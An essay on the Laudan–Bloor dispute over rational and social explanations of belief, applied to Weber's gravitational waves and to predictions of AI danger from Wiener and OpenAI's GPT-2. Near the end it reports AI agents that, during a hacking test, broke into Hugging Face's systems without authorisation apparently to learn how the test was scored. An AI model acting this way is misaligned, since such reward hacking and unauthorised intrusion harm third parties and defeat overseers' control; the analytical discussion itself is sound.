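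It is less clear that Bloor would accept the weaker claim. In 2011 he described rational causes as "really nothing more than a species of social causes". According to Martin Kusch, who also works on the sociology of knowledge, Bloor told him that each kind of reason is identical with a kind of social thing. Yet in his 1984 conference paper Bloor had compared reasoning to eating. Everyone gets hungry, and every culture has rules about what to eat and when, so we need both biology and sociology to understand a meal. He added that the force of reason is the force of society "where it is not animal instinct". If part of that force is instinct, then reasons aren't entirely social on his own account. He would lose very little by accepting the weaker claim, since it is enough to defeat the rule of 1977.

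### The afterword and the appendix

Bloor answered his critics again in an afterword to the second edition of *Knowledge and Social Imagery* in 1991. Shahryari cites the replies there to Newton-Smith and the philosopher John Worrall, in which Bloor again insisted that social factors are present in all science. By then he had less need to persuade philosophers. In *Critical Notice*, a review of the new edition, Fuller (1993) called Bloor's encounter with them unproductive but said that it had launched a field, science and technology studies, whose members explain science without using philosophers' norms.

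Slezak (1994), in *The social construction of social constructionism*, accused Bloor of retreating without admitting it. Bloor had said that no criticism since 1975 had given him reason to modify his text. But Slezak found that the text had changed in places, and argued that the changes hid how absurd Bloor had originally made his opponents' position look. He also thought the afterword defended much weaker claims than the book had made in 1976.

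The charge about the text is serious because a reader who checks an early critic's quotations against the second edition may wrongly conclude that the critic misquoted Bloor. The charge about weaker claims is less damaging because the weaker symmetry principle in Bloor's 1981 reply was already enough to defeat the arationality assumption. But Bloor was wrong to keep presenting it as his original principle.

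Laudan added his appendix in 1996. According to Feher, he wrote that he had found Bloor's response "instructive in a number of ways", but that he was still uneasy about the strong programme. He also restated his main contrast, now equating rational beliefs with "deliberative" ones and irrational beliefs with "nondeliberative" ones.

The new terms answer part of Bloor's complaint about the two meanings of "rational", because "deliberative" describes only how someone reached a belief. But Laudan continued to equate "deliberative" with "rational", so Feher's objection about bad reasons still applies.

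The restated contrast also doesn't help the arationality assumption. Suppose we amend the rule so that sociologists may explain only nondeliberative beliefs. A jury spends two days discussing a case and convicts the wrong man. The jurors deliberated, so the sociologist must not explain their mistake, even if most of them gave in to a confident foreman with a good job. A nurse sees at a glance that a patient is seriously ill, and she is right. She didn't deliberate, so the sociologist may explain her belief, even though it shows good judgment.

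Jurors deliberate together, and so do scientists in seminars, on committees and when they referee each other's papers. Who gets to speak, and whom the others believe, can affect the conclusion. Such deliberation is itself a social process, so it can't mark the limit of what sociologists may explain.

Laudan and Bloor agreed that all beliefs have causes and that reasons can be among them. They still disagreed about underdetermination. In *The underdetermination of theory by data and the "strong programme"*, Okasha (2000) later found both sides' arguments on this point unsuccessful.

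They disagreed mainly about when an explanation is complete. Suppose a historian discovers that Pearson chose his coefficient after long deliberation, because he wanted results he could compare with those for height. Laudan could accept this as a complete explanation. Bloor would consider it incomplete until the historian had also explained why comparability mattered so much more to Pearson than to Yule, and Bloor expected social causes to be part of the answer.

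Laudan also disagreed with Barnes and Bloor about whether Pearson or Yule could have had the better standard in any sense beyond the approval of some group. Laudan thought one of them could, because he believed we can judge methods by how well they serve the aims of science. Barnes and Bloor thought such a judgment would only apply another locally accepted standard. A historian could explain Pearson's choice as fully as Bloor wanted without taking a side in this disagreement.

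## Proposals for a position between Laudan and Bloor, 1984 to 2021

Jennings rejected Laudan's rule in *Truth, rationality and the sociology of science*, while other philosophers tried to replace it. Most of them agreed with Bloor that every belief has causes worth investigating, and with Laudan that good reasons differ from other causes in an important way. They disagreed about what the difference is. A dispute in physics is a good test of their proposals, because a sociologist and a philosopher both studied it closely and disagreed about how to explain the outcome.

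### Weber's gravitational waves

General relativity predicts that accelerating masses give off gravitational waves, which are far too weak for ordinary instruments to detect. In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber built a detector that he thought was sensitive enough, and in 1969 he announced that it had detected them. As Iseda recounts, other physicists tried and failed to repeat the result. By 1975 they agreed that something had been wrong with Weber's experiment.

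Harry Collins, the Bath sociologist, interviewed the physicists and argued that their experiments could not have settled the matter. Physicists have to know what a detector should detect before they can tell whether it works, but they need a working detector to find out whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. The physicists told him that they had also considered how honest, skilled and intelligent the experimenters were, whether they worked in industry or at a university, whether they had run a large laboratory, and what nationality they were.

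Many physicists also said Weber's detector had failed calibration, a test with signals of known strength. Collins thought relying on this test was mere conservatism, because a detector's response to one kind of signal may not show how it would respond to another.

The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the physicists had good scientific reasons for rejecting Weber's results. Weber processed his data with a non-linear method, while most of his critics used a linear one, and he blamed their failures on this difference. But a few critics tried a non-linear method and still found nothing. Weber also admitted an error in his data analysis. Franklin accepted that the physicists had no formal rule for when to reject a result, but he denied that this made their decision unreasonable.

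Franklin seems to have the stronger argument. Weber could always have found another difference between his detector and his critics' detectors, but he had named a particular one, and they had tested it. Physicists did detect gravitational waves in 2015, but with far more sensitive instruments, and those waves were much weaker than the ones Weber had claimed to find.

Collins answered that he had never called the physicists unreasonable. He accepted that their scientific reasons had played an important part, but thought they weren't enough to reach a conclusion, and that reasonableness is itself "a social category".

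Laudan's rule is hard to apply here. If Franklin is right, physicists rejected Weber's claim because the merits favoured rejecting it, so the rule does not allow a sociological explanation. If Collins is right, the merits did not settle the choice, and the rule allows one. A sociologist would therefore have to answer the main question of her research before she was allowed to begin. Under the strong programme she can start at once. She must also ask the same questions about Weber and his critics, who all had reasons for their views and reputations to protect.

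### Trust in other laboratories

Some of the considerations on Collins's list are better evidence than they look. Suppose a physicist thinks it equally likely that waves as strong as Weber's exist and that they don't. A careful laboratory would miss such waves 10% of the time, and a careless one 60% of the time. If there are no such waves, either laboratory will correctly report nothing 95% of the time. After the careful laboratory reports nothing, the probability that the waves exist is

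0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10.

After the same report from the careless laboratory, it is still about 0.39. The physicist is therefore right to ask who ran the experiment. Nationality would be relevant only if he could infer something from it about the quality of the work, which he probably couldn't.

Ernan McMullin's distinctions help to sort such a list. In *The Rational and the Social*, McMullin (1981) separates epistemic factors from non-epistemic ones and divides the epistemic factors into standard and non-standard. Calibration is presumably a standard epistemic factor. Kepler's comparison of the Sun to God the Father, which he took as a reason to think that the Sun moves the planets, would be a non-standard one. A physicist's hope of promotion is non-epistemic.

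McMullin uses these distinctions to reject two policies. He says that Lakatos and Laudan presume that standard epistemic factors are at work, and that the Edinburgh sociologists place no restriction on social explanation. If historians give up both policies, they have to find out in each case which factors mattered, without assuming that a good decision had only standard causes or that every decision had important non-epistemic ones. McMullin also published a paper with nearly the same title alongside Laudan's and Bloor's in *Scientific rationality* (1984).

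McMullin had a further reason to distrust Laudan's verdicts. Laudan looked for a theory of rationality that fit episodes in the history of science that seem intuitively rational. McMullin's later survey, *Philosophy of Science, 1950-2000*, objects that we already need some idea of rationality to pick the episodes. Franklin would probably include the rejection of Weber, while someone persuaded by Collins might not. A theory that depended on which episodes they chose could hardly settle their disagreement.

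McMullin (1983) also explains how scientists can disagree without anyone being irrational or influenced from outside. In *Values in Science*, he argues that choosing a theory is more like making a value judgement than following a rule. Scientists judge both how accurate or simple a theory is and how much accuracy and simplicity matter, just as we can judge both how fast an antelope is and how much speed matters in an antelope compared with strength. They make these judgements from experience and skill, so competent people will differ. McMullin doesn't extend this tolerance to feelings and ideologies, because he sees no reason to think that human emotions are a reliable guide to nature.

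The main difficulty for McMullin, as Bloor suggested in his reply, is that an epistemic factor can have a social cause. If one physicist gives failed replications more weight than another does, it may be because he trained in a laboratory that a false alarm had embarrassed. McMullin can keep his distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic factors if he uses it only to describe what scientists considered, and lets the historian ask separately why they considered it. But then she can't use the distinction to decide where to stop looking for social causes.

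In *Vindicating Science*, Boudry and Pigliucci say that Laudan and the more radical sociologists both assume that social influence and rationality exclude each other. They trace the assumption partly to memory. Most of us know that dolphins are mammals but can't remember who told us, so the belief seems to have come from nowhere. We notice the causes of a belief mainly when it is odd, such as the belief that Elvis is alive. This may explain why Laudan's rule seems natural, but it doesn't refute the rule. The careful laboratory example is better evidence against it, because there a judgement about other people makes the physicist's conclusion more rational.

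### Psychology and programs that rediscover laws

Laudan and Bloor said little about what happens in a scientist's mind between reading the evidence and changing a belief. In *Mind, Society, and the Growth of Knowledge*, Thagard (1994) proposes that historians explain such changes by mental processes and social relations together. For example, Lavoisier came to prefer his oxygen theory because it explained the facts about burning more coherently than the phlogiston theory did. But he learned many of those facts from other people. Guyton de Morveau showed him in 1772 that metals gain weight when heated in air, Priestley showed him experiments with mercury in 1774, and Lavoisier's wife, Marie, translated English papers for him. His income from collecting taxes paid for his experiments.

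Social relations also help to explain how the theory spread. French chemists depended on the academicians in Paris for jobs and rewards, so they had good reason to follow them. English chemists were scattered and often amateurs, and they resisted in more varied ways. The French chemists' dependence was a social cause of their accepting the better theory, and Laudan's rule would forbid a historian to mention it if they were rational to accept the theory.

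Thagard doesn't say how much weight to give each kind of cause, because he thinks this varies from case to case. But his examples suggest that he still partly follows the older policy, since he emphasizes mental processes when explaining why people accepted a respectable theory and social factors when the theory is disreputable. He expects mental processes to matter most in explaining why the biologist T. H. Huxley accepted Darwin's theory, and social factors to matter most in explaining why American industrialists embraced Social Darwinism. He may be right, but a historian would have to investigate both cases to know.

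In 1989 Peter Slezak had used research on mental processes much more aggressively, arguing that computer programs had refuted the strong programme by rediscovering scientific laws. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed one of these programs, BACON, which searched tables of numbers for patterns. It divided one quantity by another if the two rose together, and multiplied them if one rose while the other fell. When it reached a quantity that stayed the same, it reported a law.

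Here is how these rules lead to Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, *D*, to the time it takes to orbit, *P*. *D* is in multiples of the Earth's distance, and *P* is in years.

| | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

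*D* and *P* rise together, so the program divides *D* by *P*. *D* rises while *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies them and gets *D*²/*P*. That product also rises while *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies these two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is almost the same for all three planets.

Slezak argues that a program found the law even though it has no class, career or nationality. If so, social causes aren't necessary for scientific discovery, and Bloor was wrong to say that they are always present.

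The usual reply is that people chose the data and the problem. BACON's programmers gave it two columns of numbers that they already knew to be related. Kepler had to work out which facts about the planets belonged together, using observations that Tycho Brahe had made with the Danish king's support. The programmers also decided how close to equal the numbers in a column had to be. If they had required exact equality, the program would not have found the law in this table, because the number for Jupiter is 1.001.

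The reply successfully defends Bloor's claim that social causes contribute to all scientific knowledge, because such causes contributed to BACON's results too. But the contribution it identifies isn't very interesting. The king's money helps to explain why Kepler had good figures, but not why those figures gave *D*³/*P*² rather than, say, *D*²/*P*. Anyone who applied the two rules to the same columns would get the same answer, whatever their interests. So Slezak has a good argument against a sociologist who thinks that interests shape every step from data to law.

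### Which asymmetries a rationalist needs

In 1990 the philosopher John Worrall set out to clarify which asymmetries a rationalist is committed to, and to improve on the versions that Lakatos, Laudan and Newton-Smith had defended. After the exchange between Laudan and Bloor, a rationalist can grant that rational beliefs have social causes, and that we can't tell from a belief's merits how a particular person came to hold it.

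He does need to claim that evidence sometimes explains one belief and not another. Suppose two physicists read about the same failed replications in 1974. The first gives up on Weber's waves, but would have kept believing in them if the replications had succeeded. The second, a friend of Weber's, still believes in them and would have done so whatever the replications showed. The replications help to explain the first physicist's belief but not the second's. Similarly, a working thermometer reads 20 °C because the room is at 20 °C, but a broken one stuck at 20 would give that reading at any temperature.

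This is a much better asymmetry than Laudan's, because a historian can discover it only by investigating both physicists. Bloor could hardly object to it if symmetry means only being open to every kind of cause. Sociologists can still ask how the first physicist learned to respond to evidence, just as we can ask who made the working thermometer.

However, responding to evidence isn't the same as being rational. A physicist who disliked Weber and would have rejected his claims whatever the evidence would still have ended up on the right side in 1975, just as the stuck thermometer is sometimes right. Someone may also respond to evidence but demand far too much of it. If Weber's friend would have changed his mind after 20 failed replications but not after 10, the evidence has some influence on him. The asymmetry then becomes a matter of degree, and the historian can't sort the physicists into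 two groups and give each its own type of explanation.

### Reliable methods

Tim Lewens argued in 2005 that a scientific realist, who thinks that science can tell us what the world is really like, can accept all four tenets of the strong programme. A realist who is also an externalist about knowledge can even accept fairly strong versions of symmetry. Externalists think a belief is well supported if it comes from a reliable method, whether or not the believer can show that the method is reliable, while internalists think the support must come from the believer's own reasoning.

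Suppose two fishermen in different harbours each plan their trips by a printed tide table, which their fathers taught them to trust. The first man's printer calculates the table carefully, while the second man's printer copies last year's. The explanation of the two men's beliefs about tomorrow's tide is symmetrical, because we cite the same type of cause, upbringing, for both. Yet an externalist can say that only the first man's belief is well supported, because of how the printers made the tables.

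Lewens also allows the appropriate standards of rationality to vary between communities. Trusting the printed table is a good policy in the first harbour and a bad one in the second. But he rejects Barnes and Bloor's claim that there is no difference between being rational and being locally accepted as rational. Even if everyone in the second harbour approves of the table, boats that rely on it will run aground. Lewens thinks that Barnes and Bloor's argument depends on internalism. If people could defend their standards only by appeal to other standards they already accepted, rationality might well seem to be nothing more than local acceptance. For an externalist, the table can be reliable even if nobody in the harbour can defend it.

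This proposal explains a good deal about Weber. He and his critics all looked for signals in noisy data and trusted their own methods of analysis. If Franklin is right, Weber's method was less reliable, but he may have come to trust it much as they came to trust theirs. A sociologist could then ask why physicists found the fault within about six years. Perhaps it was because several laboratories could build their own detectors and had something to gain by proving Weber wrong. Iseda suggests research of this kind. He compares rationality to fitness in biology, which explains little until someone identifies the traits that make an animal fit. Similarly, sociologists would identify the institutions that make a community's methods reliable.

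Lewens's position depends on how we describe a method. If both fishermen are "trusting a printed table", their beliefs have the same type of cause, but they are also using the same method, and it's unclear how that method can be reliable for one and not for the other. If one is "trusting a carefully calculated table" and the other "trusting a copied table", the methods clearly differ in reliability, but the causes look different too. An externalist can use the broad description to explain the beliefs and the narrow one to evaluate them, but would still need to say why each description is the right one for its purpose.

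### Following a norm

Freedman accepts more of Barnes and Bloor's position than Lewens does. She agrees that standards of rationality come only from society and that every belief needs a causal explanation. But she denies that the same types of cause can explain them all, because people sometimes adopt a belief because it meets a standard they are committed to.

In one of Freedman's examples, she sees a bird on her windowsill and believes that it is there. Her eyesight explains this belief. The next day she considers whether to trust it. She was wide awake, the sun was out, nothing blocked her view and she heard the bird chirp, so she concludes that she formed the belief reliably. What she believes about the bird hasn't changed, but she now also believes it because it passed a test. Freedman thinks that a commitment to such a test is a special type of cause, and asks whether we could put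 it in the same class as a grudge or a mind-altering drug.

Freedman's more serious example is a Jehovah's Witness she knows, who was raped by a man she had met in a bar. Other survivors told the woman that she was not responsible at all, but her religious community, which forbids drinking and flirting with men, held her responsible. The woman blamed herself because she thought this was the only rational explanation of what had happened. Freedman argues that we can't explain this belief without mentioning the standards of the woman's community.

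This example shows how much Freedman's asymmetry differs from Laudan's. The woman is wrong to blame herself, but she reached her belief by following a norm, just as Freedman did when she checked her belief about the bird. The same type of cause can therefore explain both a belief we approve of and one we reject. Freedman's argument works well against anyone who thinks that all beliefs have one type of cause, but less well against Bloor, who mainly wanted to stop investigators from choosing the type of cause according to their own opinion of the belief.

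Freedman says that we need a classification of causes that includes commitment to norms, but she doesn't provide one, and some cases are hard to classify. For example, a physicist might stop believing Weber in 1975 because everyone else in his department has. He may be following a sensible norm, that one should listen to colleagues who know more about detectors, or he may just want to avoid arguments. We could try to find out whether he would have done the same if his colleagues had known nothing about detectors, but he may not know the answer himself.

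### Reasonable mistakes

In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), the philosopher Neil Levy argued that norms like this one lead many people into error. He thinks that when people reject what experts say about subjects such as climate change and vaccines, their beliefs are mostly rational responses to the evidence they have. Psychologists often explain these beliefs by biases and lazy thinking instead.

Levy argues that people can check very little for themselves. Few of those who accept climate science have examined the climate models; they believe the scientists because people they trust do. Someone who rejects climate science may also be relying on people he trusts, and he has probably heard from impressive-looking experts paid by an oil company. Levy calls such an environment polluted. He thinks someone who rejects the science may reason as well as someone who accepts it, but from worse information.

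Levy's argument has a strange consequence for Laudan's rule, although Levy wasn't proposing a new rule for sociologists. Suppose two students began their doctorates in 1970, one with Weber and the other with one of his critics. Each trusted his supervisor, who knew far more about detectors than he did. If that trust was reasonable, both students were rational, and under Laudan's rule a sociologist may not explain what either of them believed. Yet the obvious explanation for their disagreement is that they joined different laboratories. If Levy is right about most bad beliefs, Laudan's rule excludes many of the errors that sociologists are best able to explain.

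The strong programme can easily account for this. Trust explains both students' beliefs, and the sociologist can then ask how each came to trust the person he did. Levy's view also fits Lewens's position, since the students are like the fishermen with their tide tables.

Levy's critics can object that his standard for rationality is too low. If it is always reasonable to believe the people we trust, almost nobody is irrational. Feher found the same problem in Laudan's 1981 definition. Weber's student may have been reasonable in 1970, but by 1975 he had surely heard about the failed replications and should have wondered about his supervisor.

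People also have some choice about whom to trust. Thagard cites experiments by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, which suggest that people can't believe whatever they like, but their wishes affect which evidence they remember and how they use it. A man who doesn't want to give up his car may find the oil company's expert more convincing than he otherwise would. Levy could still be right about a neighbour who trusts the same expert because everyone he knows does. The two men might give the same reasons for their beliefs, so to tell them apart we would have to find out whether the first man would still trust the expert if the expert told him to sell his car.

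## Correct and mistaken predictions of AI danger under Laudan's rule

Predictions are a good test of Laudan's rule because we can often find out when someone made a prediction, what reasons they gave, and whether it came true. A prediction of AI danger is a dated claim that AI systems will cause, or become able to cause, a stated kind of harm. Laudan and Bloor did not discuss such predictions in their exchange, and they might have disagreed with parts of this application of the rule to AI.

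### Good reasons and good luck

Suppose that a security officer at each of two banks, in different countries, tests an AI system that imitates voices. In both tests the system fools the bank's own staff in 40 of 50 calls, and each officer predicts that criminals will use it to rob the bank's customers within two years. The first officer's prediction comes true, but the second's does not, because the developer withdraws the system from the second bank's country a month later. Each bank also has a customer who makes the same prediction as the officer because he saw it happen in a film.

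| | The prediction came true | The prediction did not come true |
|---|---|---|
| Rational at the time | The officer at the first bank | The officer at the second bank |
| Not rational at the time | The customer at the first bank | The customer at the second bank |

Laudan's rule treats the officers and the customers differently. Both officers' tests explain their predictions, so a sociologist may not explain those predictions, but she may explain why both customers took a film so seriously. Whether a prediction was correct makes no difference, since the developer withdrew the system only after the second officer had made her prediction. The customer at the first bank was right by luck, as Ben was when the smudged figure turned out to be 16.

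Most of us are inclined to separate the columns instead, which leads to a sociology of error. To see how much this matters, suppose 100 people each make a prediction of AI danger. Half of the predictions are well reasoned, and 70% of those come true, compared with 30% of the rest.

| | Came true | Did not come true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well reasoned | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Not well reasoned | 15 | 35 | 50 |
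| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A historian who looks for social causes only when a prediction fails will study the 50 mistaken predictions in the right-hand column. One who follows Laudan's rule will study the 50 in the lower row, which people made without good reasons. Only 35 predictions are in both groups. Laudan's rule also calls for a sociological explanation of 15 of the 50 correct predictions, but not of the 15 mistaken ones that good reasons already explain.

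The outcome is still some evidence of how well a person reasoned. If the historian knows only that a prediction came true, she can infer a 70% chance that it was well reasoned. But if she sorts all 100 predictions by outcome, she will put 30 in the wrong group. If careful reasoning helps less, so that 60% of the well-reasoned predictions come true and 40% of the others, she will misplace 40. New technology is hard to predict, so the second set of figures may be more realistic.

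Bloor would want to explain all 100 predictions. He would ask the same questions about each person, such as where she worked, whom she trusted, and what she had seen AI systems do. He and Laudan would agree that the outcome shouldn't determine the type of explanation, but they would disagree about the 50 well-reasoned ones.

Real predictions are often hard to assign to a row or column. The three below come from 1960, 2019 and 2023.

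### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) warned that machines could escape their makers' control, and gave several reasons.

The first came from programs that learned to play checkers. These programs gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces on each side, and adjusted the weights based on which games they had won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a program could beat the person who had written it. He concluded that learning machines could develop strategies their programmers hadn't foreseen.

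He also argued that machines work too fast for us to correct them. We may eventually understand everything a machine does, but if that takes us longer than the machine needs to finish, our understanding comes too late. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall only after it is too late to brake.

Wiener's remaining argument was that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. A bottle factory programmed for maximum production, for example, may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. Wiener also thought that armies might use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack, and would have to train them on war games, since nobody could survive enough real wars to provide the data. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

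Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, published his refutation in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and gives out nothing that people haven't put in, except when it malfunctions (extract in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

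Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than their tone suggests. Wiener's bottle factory has no will of its own, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. Machines could therefore have only the purposes people give them, as Samuel held, and still be dangerous when people state those purposes badly, as Wiener argued.

#### The outcome

In 2023, Pessimists Archive's *The original AI doomer* discussed a 1949 draft by Wiener and concluded that his prophecies "didn't come true". That was a reasonable summary at the time, at least of his more dramatic warnings.

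It is less accurate now. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published reports on an attack that OpenAI's AI agents had carried out in July. During a test of their hacking abilities, the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone's authorisation. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. This is related to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure.

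The incident resembles Wiener's war game, where the machine wins on points at the expense of what its owners want. It also supports his argument about speed, since OpenAI didn't find that its agents were probably responsible until about a week after the attack ended. But Wiener also wrote that if machines became ever more capable, their dominance over people would come "nearer and nearer". Agents that break into one company's computers, and that people then contain, are far from dominating mankind. So only part of his warning has come true. He gave no date for the rest, so nobody can say that it has failed.

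#### What Laudan would ask

A follower of Laudan would leave the events of 2026 out of the explanation and ask what it was rational to believe in 1960. I think Wiener had good reasons to expect harm from fast machines with badly stated purposes. The argument for that harm needs only a few assumptions about machines, and people had often seen instructions go wrong when someone followed them literally. He had much weaker reasons to expect machines to dominate us. He admitted that the checkers programs were still clumsy at the end of a game, and he relied partly on an analogy with clever Greek slaves who controlled their Roman masters.

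Laudan distinguishes between accepting a theory and pursuing it. In 1960 it was probably rational to investigate whether machines might come to dominate people, but too early to accept that they would.

Samuel had good reasons to say that the machines of 1960 had no will, but this doesn't show that they were harmless, as the bottle factory example illustrates. Under Laudan's rule, a sociologist may therefore explain why Wiener went on to compare machines with rebellious slaves and why Samuel went on to say that AI was no threat, but not Wiener's worry about purposes or Samuel's denial that machines have a will.

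This is an awkward way to study two short articles. If working for IBM made Samuel more willing to say that AI was no threat, it may also have drawn him to the argument about the will he used to support that conclusion.

#### What Bloor would ask

Bloor would ask about the social position of both men. Samuel's employer, IBM, sold computers, which many people feared, so it clearly had something to gain from his view. The historian Sungook Hong reports in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong 2004) that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, and that critics expected automation to put people out of work. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper page from 1960 on which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains won't take over the world.

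Wiener had a social position too. Hong notes that he had developed cybernetics partly from wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. He was also writing when many people feared a nuclear war that could begin at the push of a button. These circumstances may help explain why he chose a war machine as an example.

But Samuel's job can't be the whole explanation. In March 1981, writing from Stanford University, he drafted comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers for a mathematician in Pittsburgh, and he still thought that Wiener's fears were "largely unjustified" (Samuel 1981). IBM may have encouraged this opinion in 1960, but he still held it 21 years later, when he didn't need to please the company. Perhaps he had seen computers do much more good than harm.

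The draft is also a good example of what Bloor objected to. Wiener had seen no great harm in computers in the earlier paper, which Samuel dates to 1952. Samuel calls this paper level-headed and says Wiener held that view because he thought computers would always be much more limited than brains. He attributes the later warnings to an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. So Samuel gives a reason for the opinion he shares and a psychological cause for the one he rejects, although Wiener gave many reasons in his 1960 article.

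Samuel's explanation breaks both Laudan's rule and Bloor's, because he judges the fears by how things turned out rather than by the reasons Wiener had in 1960.

Wiener treated his opponents in much the same way. He wrote that the public's attitude came from an imperfect understanding of modern machines. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" and that the word "machine" had bamboozled some people. These explanations fit Samuel poorly, because he understood the checkers program better than anyone.

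The dates also make it hard to explain Wiener's warning by the evidence in his article. Pessimists Archive quotes his 1949 draft, where he already says that machines will do what we ask and not what we ought to ask, and supports this with old stories about genies and wishes. The checkers programs he described in 1960 can't have given him a worry he had in 1949, though they may have strengthened it or persuaded him that it was urgent. Under Laudan's 1981 definition, which requires the reasons to come before the belief, a historian would have to separate Wiener's older reasons from his newer ones. Laudan's 1977 rule doesn't require this, so a historian who followed it might wrongly conclude that the checkers programs had convinced Wiener.

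### GPT-2, 2019

Almost sixty years later, OpenAI made a more precise prediction about a particular system, GPT-2. This was a language model, a program trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a passage for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI was releasing only a much smaller version of the model, because people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in large quantities.

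As evidence, OpenAI reported that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. With further training on Amazon reviews, it could write a review to match a chosen star rating. Political groups were already using fake accounts and automated tools to harass people online, so it was reasonable to think that some of them would want cheaper text. OpenAI also said it was "not sure that it is the right decision".

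This doubt matters when we ask whether OpenAI was rational. It only had to believe that the risk of serious misuse was large enough to justify waiting a few months, even if such misuse was unlikely. A family that keeps a fire extinguisher hasn't made a mistake just because the house never burns down. So if nobody had ever misused GPT-2, that alone wouldn't show that OpenAI had reasoned badly.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 345 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. The company said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) that malicious use of the August version, or findings by its research partners, could still change its plan to release the full model.

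OpenAI's partners found that the model could be misused. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and the 355-million-parameter version, apparently the one released in May, 6.07. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more willing to release it. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but said it couldn't know about every threat.

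#### Three versions of the prediction

Whether OpenAI was right depends on how we read its prediction. If it predicted that people would misuse GPT-2 on a large scale in 2019, the evidence from November is against it. If it predicted only that the model could write usable propaganda, the Middlebury researchers largely confirmed this before the full release.

OpenAI's prediction also covered large language models in general, and later models are more relevant to that part. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". Yet some people did use the models for propaganda. In January 2023 Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses Propaganda and Hacking Risks, Researchers Say* (2023) described a report by six researchers, two of them from OpenAI's policy staff, who thought that language models would probably transform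 online influence operations. By May 2024 OpenAI had disrupted five covert operations in three months, according to its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), but the operations didn't seem to have gained much audience by using its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) still lists influence operations, scams and spam among the uses it tries to prevent.

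So OpenAI was right about several kinds of misuse, wrong about when they would become common, and perhaps wrong about how much difference they would make. All this evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which can see misuse of its own services much better than misuse of other people's models. This limitation matters more as models get cheaper to train. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, estimated that anyone could train a model as good as GPT-2 for about $20.

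Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later joined the AI company Anthropic, has looked back at the decision. In a passage that Willison quotes, Clark compares it to investing, where someone can make a correct prediction and still lose money by getting the timing wrong. *GPT2 five years on* quotes another passage, in which he advises against policies that depend on a very confident view of one future risk.

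#### Evidence and publicity

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the day after the announcement that some critics thought OpenAI had withheld the model to get media attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

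Under Laudan's rule, the critics may use publicity to explain OpenAI's belief that the model was dangerous only if the evidence available in February 2019 can't explain it. I think that evidence explains fairly well why OpenAI believed people could misuse the model. It is weaker support for the belief that a few months' delay would help, since OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. The rule therefore allows the critics' explanation for the second belief at most.

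Bloor would have no reason to choose between these explanations, since a company may sincerely think that its model is dangerous and also enjoy the newspaper coverage. He would add that OpenAI had prepared for this decision. In its charter, published nearly a year before, OpenAI said that it expected safety concerns to reduce how much it published. Employees who had agreed to this were probably quicker than other researchers to see GPT-2 as a case where it applied. As an institution's rule, the charter is a social cause of OpenAI's view, but it worked by influencing which evidence the employees took seriously.

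He would also ask about the critics' interests. Many researchers depend on other people's published models for their own work, so they stood to lose if companies began keeping models secret. That doesn't make their arguments bad, any more than OpenAI's interest in publicity makes its arguments bad.

We can learn more about OpenAI's reasons from how it responded to new evidence. When it released the full model, it cited the difference between 6.72 and 6.91, which a company that only wanted attention would have had little reason to care about. This supports the view that evidence affected its decision, but not conclusively, because it had already planned to release the model by then. We would have better evidence if the partners had found serious misuse in September. If OpenAI had then published anyway, we would have good grounds to doubt that the evidence mattered.

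### Biological weapons, 2023

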